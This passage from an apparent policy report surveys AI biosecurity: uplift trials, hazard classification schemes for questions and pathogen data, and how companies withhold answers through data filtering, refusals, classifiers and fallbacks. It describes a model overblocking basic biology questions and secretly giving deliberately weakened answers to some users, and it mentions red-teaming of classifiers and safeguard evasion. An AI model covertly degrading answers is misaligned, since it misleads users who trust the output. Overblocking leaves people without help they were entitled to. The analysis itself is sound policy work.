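The most direct evidence about Δ comes from uplift trials, in which researchers give some participants an AI model and compare them with others who have only the internet. Early laboratory trials were very small. In an eight-person pilot in 2024, Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well at basic tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another pilot, in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a peptide.

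*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

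Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Chance easily explains this difference. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, that gap was wider and statistically significant. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across the workflow.

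These results do not show that Δ is zero. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly reduced the novices' chances or greatly improved them.

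The researchers suggested that novices struggled to recognise wrong answers, and that watching a technique may teach it better than reading about it. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, put more of the blame on the models. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they examined chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the trial. One task required participants to choose the right DNA fragments and then assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct fragments. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that poor laboratory skills were holding the rest back. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had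 used the right fragments with the right method, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded.

The reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. The reanalysis cannot show how much more, because people who received better advice might still have failed at the laboratory work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also doubt that inexperience is much protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, since more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult to learn without a mentor.

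### Written tasks and newer models

Models have helped more with written and computer-based work, though not in the earliest trials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit, and that RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. But by 2025, in Anthropic's trials, people who spent up to two days on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon did much better with Claude Opus 4 than with the internet alone.

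In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The models often did even better on their own, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them completed most of the written tasks. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, so r may have been low for those models.

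Anthropic likewise tested written plans in trials of its 2026 models. In April 2026 it reported asking biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve participants who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, significantly better than six who had only the internet. Ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and even a perfect one would be difficult to carry out. The groups were small, and progress between models was uneven. Participants using the still older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 errors, although they could spread their 16 hours over an extra day.

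In June, Anthropic asked five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user, to plan a biological catastrophe with Claude Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. By September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic was judging its own product, and it relied heavily on written exercises.

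Laboratory trials take longer to run than new models take to appear. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the 153-person trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR considers the cost manageable, since leading biology benchmarks cost comparable amounts, and thinks future trials could be quicker. For now, a developer deciding what its newest model may answer has to extrapolate from laboratory results with older models.

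In the invented example, the decision depends on how much the model helps the attacker. Assume that an attacker without AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a model multiplies this chance by the ratio that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task. (A real attack involves many tasks, so the true multiplier could be quite different.) At their central estimate of about 1.4, Δ is 0.00004 and both sides of the inequality equal $200,000. At the top of their range, about 2.6, the left side rises to $800,000 and the developer should clearly restrict access. At the bottom, 0.74, the model makes the attacker less likely to succeed, and a restriction would only deprive legitimate users of answers.

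## Schemes for classifying hazardous information

No developer can work through that inequality from scratch for every question its model receives. In a classification scheme, experts sort information into a few levels in advance and attach a rule to each, so whoever handles a particular question or dataset only has to decide which level it belongs to.

Early lists for language models had no levels. In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 939 questions that they thought a responsible model should decline or rebut, and grouped them into five risk areas and twelve types of harm. They took the risk areas from Weidinger and colleagues, so their 248 questions on "information hazards" concerned private details and organisations' secrets. They included only questions that deserved refusal, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a model has refused. If a question could be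 read innocently, as with how to scare someone, they added a harmful scenario or dropped the question, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

### Sorting the questions people ask

BioTIER, which SecureBio released in July 2026, also contains questions that a model should answer. Marshall and colleagues sorted biology into three sets by how much harm the information could do, how easily people could misuse it, and how much scientists need it.

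The narrowest set, Catastrophe Avoidance, has 249 questions. It covers the most dangerous work with pathogens and practical matters such as getting round regulations. Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers remove this material from training data and that models refuse to discuss it with anyone except vetted researchers who need to check whether the removal worked.

The next set, Biomedical DURC, has 149 questions. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-science research whose results people could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Models should refuse these questions from the general public but answer verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work. An extra tag marks questions in either set about pathogens and toxins on official control lists, so that a developer can have models refuse those even from verified scientists.

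The remaining 144 questions make up Related Biology, and a model should always answer them. They cover 24 themes, from stem cells to parasites. Ten themes are "close to boundary", meaning that their questions seek general or well-known information about a risky subject. One question, for example, asks how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. These ten themes test whether a model can recognise a harmless question that uses alarming vocabulary.

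The team defined the benchmark's sets, then divided each set into themes and each theme into categories. Fifteen specialists in fields such as virology, microbiology and biosecurity, all with PhDs, wrote every question by hand. Each question went through three rounds of expert review and entered the benchmark only if the reviewers reached a consensus. Two of Google's Gemini models then rated the approved questions for detail, creativity, practicality and the skill they implied. Where the ratings revealed gaps in coverage, the specialists wrote more questions, which went through the same review. They also varied the questions' length, tone and framing so that a model could not do well just by reacting to words like "dangerous".

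The consensus rule makes the labels more credible. It probably also makes the benchmark easier than real life, because it excludes questions that the reviewers could not agree on.

### Sorting the data that models learn from

Removing hazardous material from training data achieves less if anyone can download the material and add it back. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, therefore propose controlling some data before AI developers obtain them. They focus mainly on specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could learn to do from them. BDLs are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

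| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition of access | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access | Logs of who uses the data and why, download limits, risk scoring and detection of unusual behaviour |
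| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that can cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity | The same, plus hardware keys, watermarks and detection across institutions |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans transmissible, virulent or able to evade immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use | The same, plus a trusted research environment, decoy data and checks on how a user types and moves the cursor |
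| BDL-4 | How variants from families likely to cause human pandemics become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance | The same, plus facial recognition, a record of where data came from and shared training of misuse detectors |

A trusted research environment is a secure computer system where researchers run their code on the data instead of taking the data away. They can take out only results that have passed a check. Researchers in England already use one, OpenSAFELY, to study health records. For the most hazardous pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose also barring researchers from taking out the raw weights of models trained inside the system.

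Some developers already voluntarily leave viral data out of their models. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that this is effective and selective but not necessarily durable, because other people can train the model further. Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that legitimate researchers should have access to the data, but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it".

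Bloomfield and colleagues base the levels on the assumption that the most dangerous abilities come from functional data, which record what a virus does and not just its genetic sequence. They reason that biology inside cells and organisms is so complicated that a sequence alone reveals little about how a virus will behave. But they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without any functional data. If sequences turn out to be enough, the strictest controls will apply to the wrong data, while the useful data will be at BDL-1, under some of the lightest controls. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels as hypotheses and call for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure what a model can then do.

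Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any. An institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the more worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind everyone, including private companies, unlike many existing US rules, which apply only to institutions that take government money.

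The deadlines and appeals respond to past failures. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to challenge. Existing DURC policies ask scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise this standard as too vague, but they use the same phrase to define each of their own restricted levels. The Board would have to replace it with more specific criteria, such as named viral families and quantities of data, before two committees could be expected to classify the same dataset the same way.

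Other proposals rate the finished models. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* recommends a review of risks and benefits whenever developers plan to train a model on sensitive biological data or can reasonably expect it to have a worrying capability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* assigns risk tiers to capabilities, and rates software that predicts biological hazards as moderate to high risk because someone could use it in reverse to find them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, has proposed access tiers for biological AI tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) presents these tiers as a complement to the data levels.

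### Sorting an organisation's own ideas

Researchers may also come up with hazardous ideas that no official list could include yet. Conjecture, a start-up working on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), published its internal policy for such ideas. The policy covered only information that might speed up development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It sorted this information by who was allowed to know it.

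Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Staff could discuss a private project with named groups, such as another research organisation, and a public project with anyone. A senior leader served as coordinator and had access to all secret and private projects. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator needed a good reason to refuse. To move a project from secret to private, all its members and the coordinator had to agree. To make a private project public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree. Anyone who intentionally leaked information, including a senior manager, would lose their job.

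Conjecture justified the short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. The same calculation underlies the unilateralist's curse, which concerns deliberate releases rather than leaks. Both assume that people act independently.

The company preferred to classify whole projects, because staff can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. It accepted that this would make some harmless information secret too. It also treated its interest in a published technique for training AI faster as hazardous information. In Bostrom's terms, this is an attention hazard, because disclosing the interest could point competitors towards the technique.

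These rules are well suited to preventing leaks, but they give outsiders little way to challenge unnecessary secrecy. Ideally, nobody without a need to know would learn even how many secret projects there were. The trusted outsiders could block a publication but not demand one. The coordinator also decided disputes about who could join a secret project and whether a leak had been intentional, although a deputy would take over if the coordinator was accused. Conjecture also warned that keeping secrets from colleagues and friends could cause emotional strain, and that a stressed or isolated employee might be more likely to reveal something.

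### Deciding who may withhold a finding

An organisation may also be tempted to call a finding hazardous because it is embarrassing or commercially valuable. To prevent this, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that AI safety researchers publish by default and need a committee's approval to withhold anything.

The committee chooses among four levels of disclosure. The default is full publication. The other three are publishing with dangerous details removed, sharing sensitive material only with vetted outsiders who agree to handle it responsibly, and delaying release until the risk has fallen. Researchers who delay release must still announce immediately that the material exists and explain why they are withholding it.

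The committee includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company can replace the outside expert with its internal safety team if the subject involves proprietary knowledge, but not if the research claims to reduce catastrophic risks. If someone will rely on the research to justify releasing an AI system or to make policy, a standing body must decide and keep minutes, much as ethics boards do for medical research.

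For each restriction, the members complete and sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how large the harm is
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce it
- which level of disclosure applies
- when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then records the level of disclosure, the categories of material withheld, the reconsideration date and the committee members' names. Anyone can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent or that the reconsideration date has passed. An objection leads to a second review, in which at least half the members must be new.

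Named reviewers have a reputation to lose if they approve a weak case, and critics know whom to question. Including the lead researcher on the committee is a weakness because that person may have the most to gain from withholding an awkward result. The procedure is also untested. Navaie scored eight well-known papers against the wider code of research standards that contains the procedure, but this tested the scoring system, not the committee.

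The table sets the schemes side by side.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Criterion | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer (Wang and colleagues) | Questions to a model | Type of harm | The researchers | Refusal or rebuttal in every case |
| BioTIER (Marshall and colleagues) | Biology questions to a model | Potential harm, ease of misuse and scientific need | Fifteen specialists, by consensus | Refusal for nearly everyone, answers for verified scientists, or answers for all |
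| Biosecurity Data Levels (Bloomfield and colleagues) | New pathogen data | What a model could learn to do | The lead scientist, then a committee or the proposed Board | Five levels of access and security |
| Internal policy (Conjecture) | An organisation's projects and ideas | Whether they might speed up AGI | Project members and a coordinator | Access for named people, named groups or everyone |
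| Adjudication protocol (Navaie) | Findings and materials from AI safety research | A documented case that release would cause harm | A committee of named reviewers | Publication, redaction, controlled access or delay |

### Two items traced through the schemes

A general account of how vaccines are made clearly belongs in BioTIER's Related Biology category, because one of the close-to-boundary themes covers types of vaccine and how well they work. A model should therefore give this account to anyone. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* points out that methods for making vaccines can also help people produce dangerous viruses, which is why the topic lies near the boundary. A request for detailed laboratory procedures might belong in Biomedical DURC for the same reason.

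The account would be classified as BDL-0 training material, because a model could not learn the properties of particular viruses from a general description. Conjecture's policy would not apply, because the account does not concern making AI more capable. Navaie's procedure would apply only if AI safety researchers wanted to leave the account out of a paper, and they would have trouble describing who could misuse it and how.

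An item described only as "restricted functional pathogen data" could be BDL-2, BDL-3 or BDL-4, depending on the viral family and on what the scientists measured. If a committee assigns it to BDL-3, a university researcher who wants to train a model on it must prove her identity and get approval for her project. She then sends her code to the trusted research environment, where software monitors her behaviour, and someone checks her results for hazardous content before she receives them.

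BioTIER classifies questions put to language models, not datasets. If the same researcher asks a model what functional data are, her question belongs in Related Biology. If she asks how to analyse these particular data, it might fall into Biomedical DURC or Catastrophe Avoidance, depending on what she wants to find out. There is no agreed way to convert between the two schemes, so approval to use the data would not guarantee her an answer from the model, and a model might help her with a question about data she has no permission to see.

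Suppose an AI safety team then uses the data to test whether a model has dangerous abilities. Under Navaie's procedure, the team could publish its method and overall results but share the sensitive material only with vetted researchers who want to repeat the test. The log would name the reviewers and give a date for reconsidering the decision. Conjecture's policy would again not apply, because it did not cover biological hazards.

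Bloomfield and colleagues propose controls only for new data. If another laboratory had published similar measurements years earlier, those would stay online even if the new dataset were held behind several layers of security. The controls would therefore be most useful for measurements unlike anything already available.

### Blurred boundaries and divided experts

A classification scheme has to divide subjects that have no natural divisions. Marshall and colleagues say that the threshold of risk in biology is currently "a gradient, not a solid line". For example, the basic reproduction number, the average number of people infected by one case when nobody is immune, is a standard concept in epidemiology, which BioTIER places in Related Biology. It is also a criterion for judging a pathogen's pandemic potential, a theme in Catastrophe Avoidance. The same concept can therefore appear both in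 a question that a model should answer for everyone and in one that it should refuse for almost everyone.

A scheme with a blurred boundary is still useful if it settles the many clear cases on either side. A middle level also makes mistakes less serious, because the answer to a borderline question can go to a verified scientist instead of being withheld from everyone. But this helps only if the developer verifies scientists. Otherwise, the model refuses everyone on both Biomedical DURC and Catastrophe Avoidance questions. The boundary already causes problems in practice, since the models that refuse the most dangerous questions make most of their mistaken refusals in themes close to it.

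Data levels have a similar problem. According to Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, how broad the restricted category must be is a "key open question". Controls on data about human pathogens alone might be too narrow to stop malicious users, while broader controls would burden more scientists.

Experts also disagree about how great the danger is. The virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* were mostly sceptical about the near-term risks of biological AI tools, and doubted even more that general-purpose models could help novices write detailed experimental plans. Many were unsure and expected their views to change. Some of this disagreement may be out of date, because the interviewees were judging earlier models and later trials found much larger benefits on written tasks. But people who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

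BioTIER's consensus does not settle such disagreements. Marshall and colleagues concede that their labels involve subjective judgement and that some edge cases may remain. Seven of the paper's authors helped to write and review the questions. The other specialists are anonymous, perhaps for good reasons, but a scientist who thinks a question is in the wrong set cannot ask its reviewers to defend their choice. Navaie's named committees and the appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would handle disagreement better, because both are built on the assumption that the first decision may be wrong.

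Without a scheme, the disagreement would remain, and each developer would make its own judgement, probably with less expertise and no obligation to explain it. Pannu told Axios that this already happens with viral data, where the lack of expert guidance leaves some developers "to make their best guess".

### What a public list gives away

A classification scheme has to describe the information that should be restricted, and the description may attract people who would misuse that information. SecureBio releases the full set of BioTIER questions only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers, although the BioTIER paper describes every theme and gives a few examples. The paper reports that most models freely answered questions on one theme in Catastrophe Avoidance but does not name the theme, though developers with access to the full set can identify it.

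The more specific a list of hazardous information is, the more it reveals. Governments already publish lists of the pathogens they regulate, so an attacker learns little from a list that classes data on human-infecting viruses as sensitive. The name of one obscure experiment would help much more. Publishing broad categories and restricting the details therefore makes sense, but rules must also be precise enough to apply consistently. If the Pathogen Data Board named particular viral families and measurements to help committees agree, it would also tell attackers which ones its experts feared most.

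Conjecture and Navaie disagree about whether to reveal that a secret exists. Conjecture advised staff that it was usually safer not to imply that they were working on anything hazardous, but asked them to be open about the policy if questioned directly. Navaie argues that researchers can publish the existence and basic rationale of a restriction without defeating it. That seems right when the danger lies in the details, such as the exact prompts used to test a model. The argument is less convincing for an idea hazard, because even a basic rationale may reveal the idea.

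### Harmless pieces that add up

Pieces of information that each deserve the lowest level may still be dangerous together, as Lewis and colleagues' comparison with a puzzle suggests. *From capability uplift to capability governance* treats data, models and other components of AI in biology as layers of a stack, and argues that the important question is whether combining them produces new speed, scale, access or autonomy. BioTIER could miss such combinations, because Marshall and colleagues tested models with one question at a time. A model that correctly answered every harmless question might still reveal too much over a long conversation.

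One response is to classify larger units. Conjecture did this by making whole projects secret, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the Board's rules should consider the quantity of data as well as the type. BDL-1 already partly accounts for accumulation. A model may learn very little from a single viral sequence, but it may learn general patterns from a large collection. However, classifying larger units also restricts more harmless material. Someone who wants one ordinary sequence would have to accept managed access because of what a model could learn from thousands.

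Another reply is to monitor what people do with the pieces. Bloomfield and colleagues propose security measures that include alerts when a user combines datasets in unusual ways or suddenly downloads far more than before. These alerts need a record of normal behaviour, or they will flag many innocent researchers. They also fail if someone collects each piece from a different provider, unless the providers share information. Bloomfield and colleagues would introduce detection across institutions at BDL-2, but the harmless pieces in this objection are mostly at BDL-0, where monitoring is optional.

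### Delay during an outbreak

The higher levels restrict the functional data on dangerous viruses that scientists need quickly in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, considers how the levels would have applied in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome sequence of the virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Studies of how mutations affected infection and immunity might have fallen under BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

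Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate the problem and say that policymakers should lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. A companion article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026), recommends that governments set up expert panels that could make such exceptions. The blog post praises the framework but says a panel would probably not have acted in time. In January 2020 nobody knew that the virus would cause a pandemic, and a panel might not yet have met.

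The levels would have delayed some research more than other research. A genome sequence without functional measurements would have been BDL-1, which requires managed access but not approval of each project. If registration took a few minutes, vaccine designers who needed only the sequence might have lost little time. Laboratories studying the effects of mutations would have waited longer. The post does not estimate this delay, which would have depended on how the committees worked.

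An automatic exception would be faster than a panel. Restrictions could lapse as soon as a public health authority confirmed a cluster of human cases, and return later unless experts decided otherwise. But restoring them would not recover data already downloaded, and a small cluster might die out after information about a very dangerous virus had been released. A compromise would be to approve laboratories in advance for emergency access, so that they could share functional data with each other on the first day of an outbreak while a panel decided whether to publish. This would favour laboratories that had registered beforehand, and might exclude a hospital in the city where the outbreak began.

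## How AI companies withhold answers

Suppose a researcher asks an AI model how to grow a weakened virus for a live vaccine. Making the vaccine requires growing the virus, so she has a good reason to ask, but someone who wanted the pathogen itself could ask the same question. The company that runs the model can withhold or restrict the answer at five layers, starting before the model exists and ending with one that may operate weeks after she logs off.

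| Layer | Cost to legitimate users | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from training data | The model is worse at the subject for everyone | Lasts until someone trains the model on the missing material |
| Trained refusal | Some harmless questions go unanswered, often without a clear reason | Comes with the weights, but others can train it away |
| Safety classifier | Harmless requests near a hazardous subject fail | Disappears, because it is separate software |
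| Fallback | A weaker answer | Disappears, because it depends on the classifier |
| Account review | Less privacy and the risk of a ban | Disappears, because nobody needs an account |

### What the model never learned

The effect of leaving a subject out of the training data is clearest in specialised biological models, such as ESM3 for proteins and Evo 2 for genomes. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, ESM3 did substantially worse on virus-related tasks after training without viral proteins. Evo 2's performance fell similarly when its training data left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus).

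The exclusion is meant to cause that decline, but it also affects legitimate users. A vaccine researcher cannot get the missing information by proving her identity, because the model does not have it.

Excluding a hazardous skill is harder in a general-purpose model, which may acquire it by learning harmless ones. In October 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

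Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and differ mainly in their later training, where Moonshot used much more computing power on hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets better at programming in general probably also gets better at exploiting faults in programs. If so, removing explicit attack material has a limited effect.

Even a modest reduction may be worthwhile in an open-weight model, because the other layers offer little protection. The US standards agency NIST reported that when the US and British governments tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 was held back in that test by limited skill, and its successor is far more skilled.

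### What the model learns to refuse

Even if the model has learned how to grow the virus, its training may lead it to refuse. El Touny (2026) explains in *Silenced by Design* that developers first show the model examples of requests with ideal replies, including refusals, and that people or other models then rate sample replies.

El Touny also summarises a 2024 classification of refusals that separates cases where a model should not answer from cases where it cannot. The first group includes information hazards, privacy and legal compliance. The second includes missing skills and missing information. Users may struggle to tell the groups apart, so if a model gives the vaccine researcher a vague reply, she may not know whether it is withholding the answer or doesn't have one.

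El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a magazine article and a think-tank report about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Both were already public, but Copilot declined, citing blocked content. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok complied. She argues that companies refuse controversial requests partly to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and that calling this safety hides an exercise of power.

One user's experience cannot establish Microsoft's motives, and the block may have come from separate software rather than the model's training. But Copilot gave El Touny a detailed reason only after further prompting, which supports her narrower complaint about transparency. She suggests it could have shown a content warning or explained the concern at the start. Either would have done Microsoft little harm, since the answer would have revealed nothing secret.

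Trained refusals remain when a developer publishes the weights, but people who have the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

### What a classifier blocks

Even if the model would answer the vaccine researcher, a safety classifier may stop it. The classifiers described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) check both the question and the answer, which is useful because an innocent-looking question can lead to a hazardous answer.

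To build a classifier, Anthropic first writes what it calls a constitution, a set of rules that separate permitted from restricted content. It then creates training examples that follow the rules, trains the classifier on them and tests the result. The company can revise the rules and retrain the classifier without retraining the main model, so this layer is easier to correct than the first two.

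Anthropic deliberately sets the classifier to block some content that is very likely harmless. This safety margin catches more of the dangerous requests that resemble ordinary ones, but honest users whose requests fall within it get no answer. A wider margin also lets a company launch a model before the company has learned to separate harmful from harmless content precisely.

Classifiers must also withstand attempts to bypass them. Before launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a technique that would defeat the classifiers across many requests. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

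### The Claude Fable 5 case

When a classifier flags a request, the company can refuse it or use a fallback, which passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic chose the fallback when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and users received a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

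Anthropic's earlier restrictions were much narrower. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it aimed its protections at certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model.

Anthropic said it made the change because well-resourced malicious actors might seek help with very risky biological research, and because models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had not trained them for the task, but they outperformed specialised protein models. This ability could help people develop gene therapies or design a dangerous virus.

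Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly. It later explained that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The drawbacks of the earlier release therefore fell mostly on biologists, while everyone else got access sooner. Anthropic also benefited, because it could start selling its best model sooner.

Users soon found that the block covered basic biology questions. One asked about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce most of its energy, and got a notice instead of an answer. The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) reports that the notice said the safeguards "may flag safe, normal content as well" and suggested Opus 4.8. Questions about cancer got the same response. According to Constantin, the overblocking became a running joke, and some users reported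 that their sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Nobody outside the company could use either model until access returned on 1 July.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology block. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now expect help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical work.

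If the new classifier is right, about 85 of every 100 biology requests that the old one diverted did not need diverting. This figure does not show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes, or whether any dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It argued that harmful and beneficial work in these fields can be very hard to tell apart. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The vaccine researcher's question would probably still trigger a fallback, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has separate arrangements for verified scientists.

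Instead of refusing a request, a company can fall back to a weaker model. This is usually better for a legitimate user, who gets some answer, knows that a weaker model wrote it, and can look elsewhere for anything it missed. But the fallback protects the public only while the weaker model can't help an attacker much. Companies have to check that this is still true whenever they replace the fallback model with a better one.

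Fable 5 also had a restriction users could not see. When someone asked for certain kinds of help developing advanced AI, the model answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic defended the measure as a way to enforce its existing ban on using Claude to develop competing models. Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't.

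Critics of secretly weakening answers have a strong case. Concealment may slow down someone who would otherwise try another approach, but honest users who trust a weakened answer may waste time on it or build something faulty. They also can't complain about a mistaken restriction they don't know about. In medicine or laboratory safety, a secretly weakened answer could itself be dangerous.

### What the company reviews afterwards

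Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so a company may keep records of what its users ask, investigate suspicious patterns and ban accounts. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including from business customers. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. Customers with confidential research, such as a vaccine company, may still object to the retention.

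Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of such reviews in biology. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm as well as good. The report also describes five cases from a longer period, all involving working scientists.

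In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and later sent sensitive requests to more permissive models.

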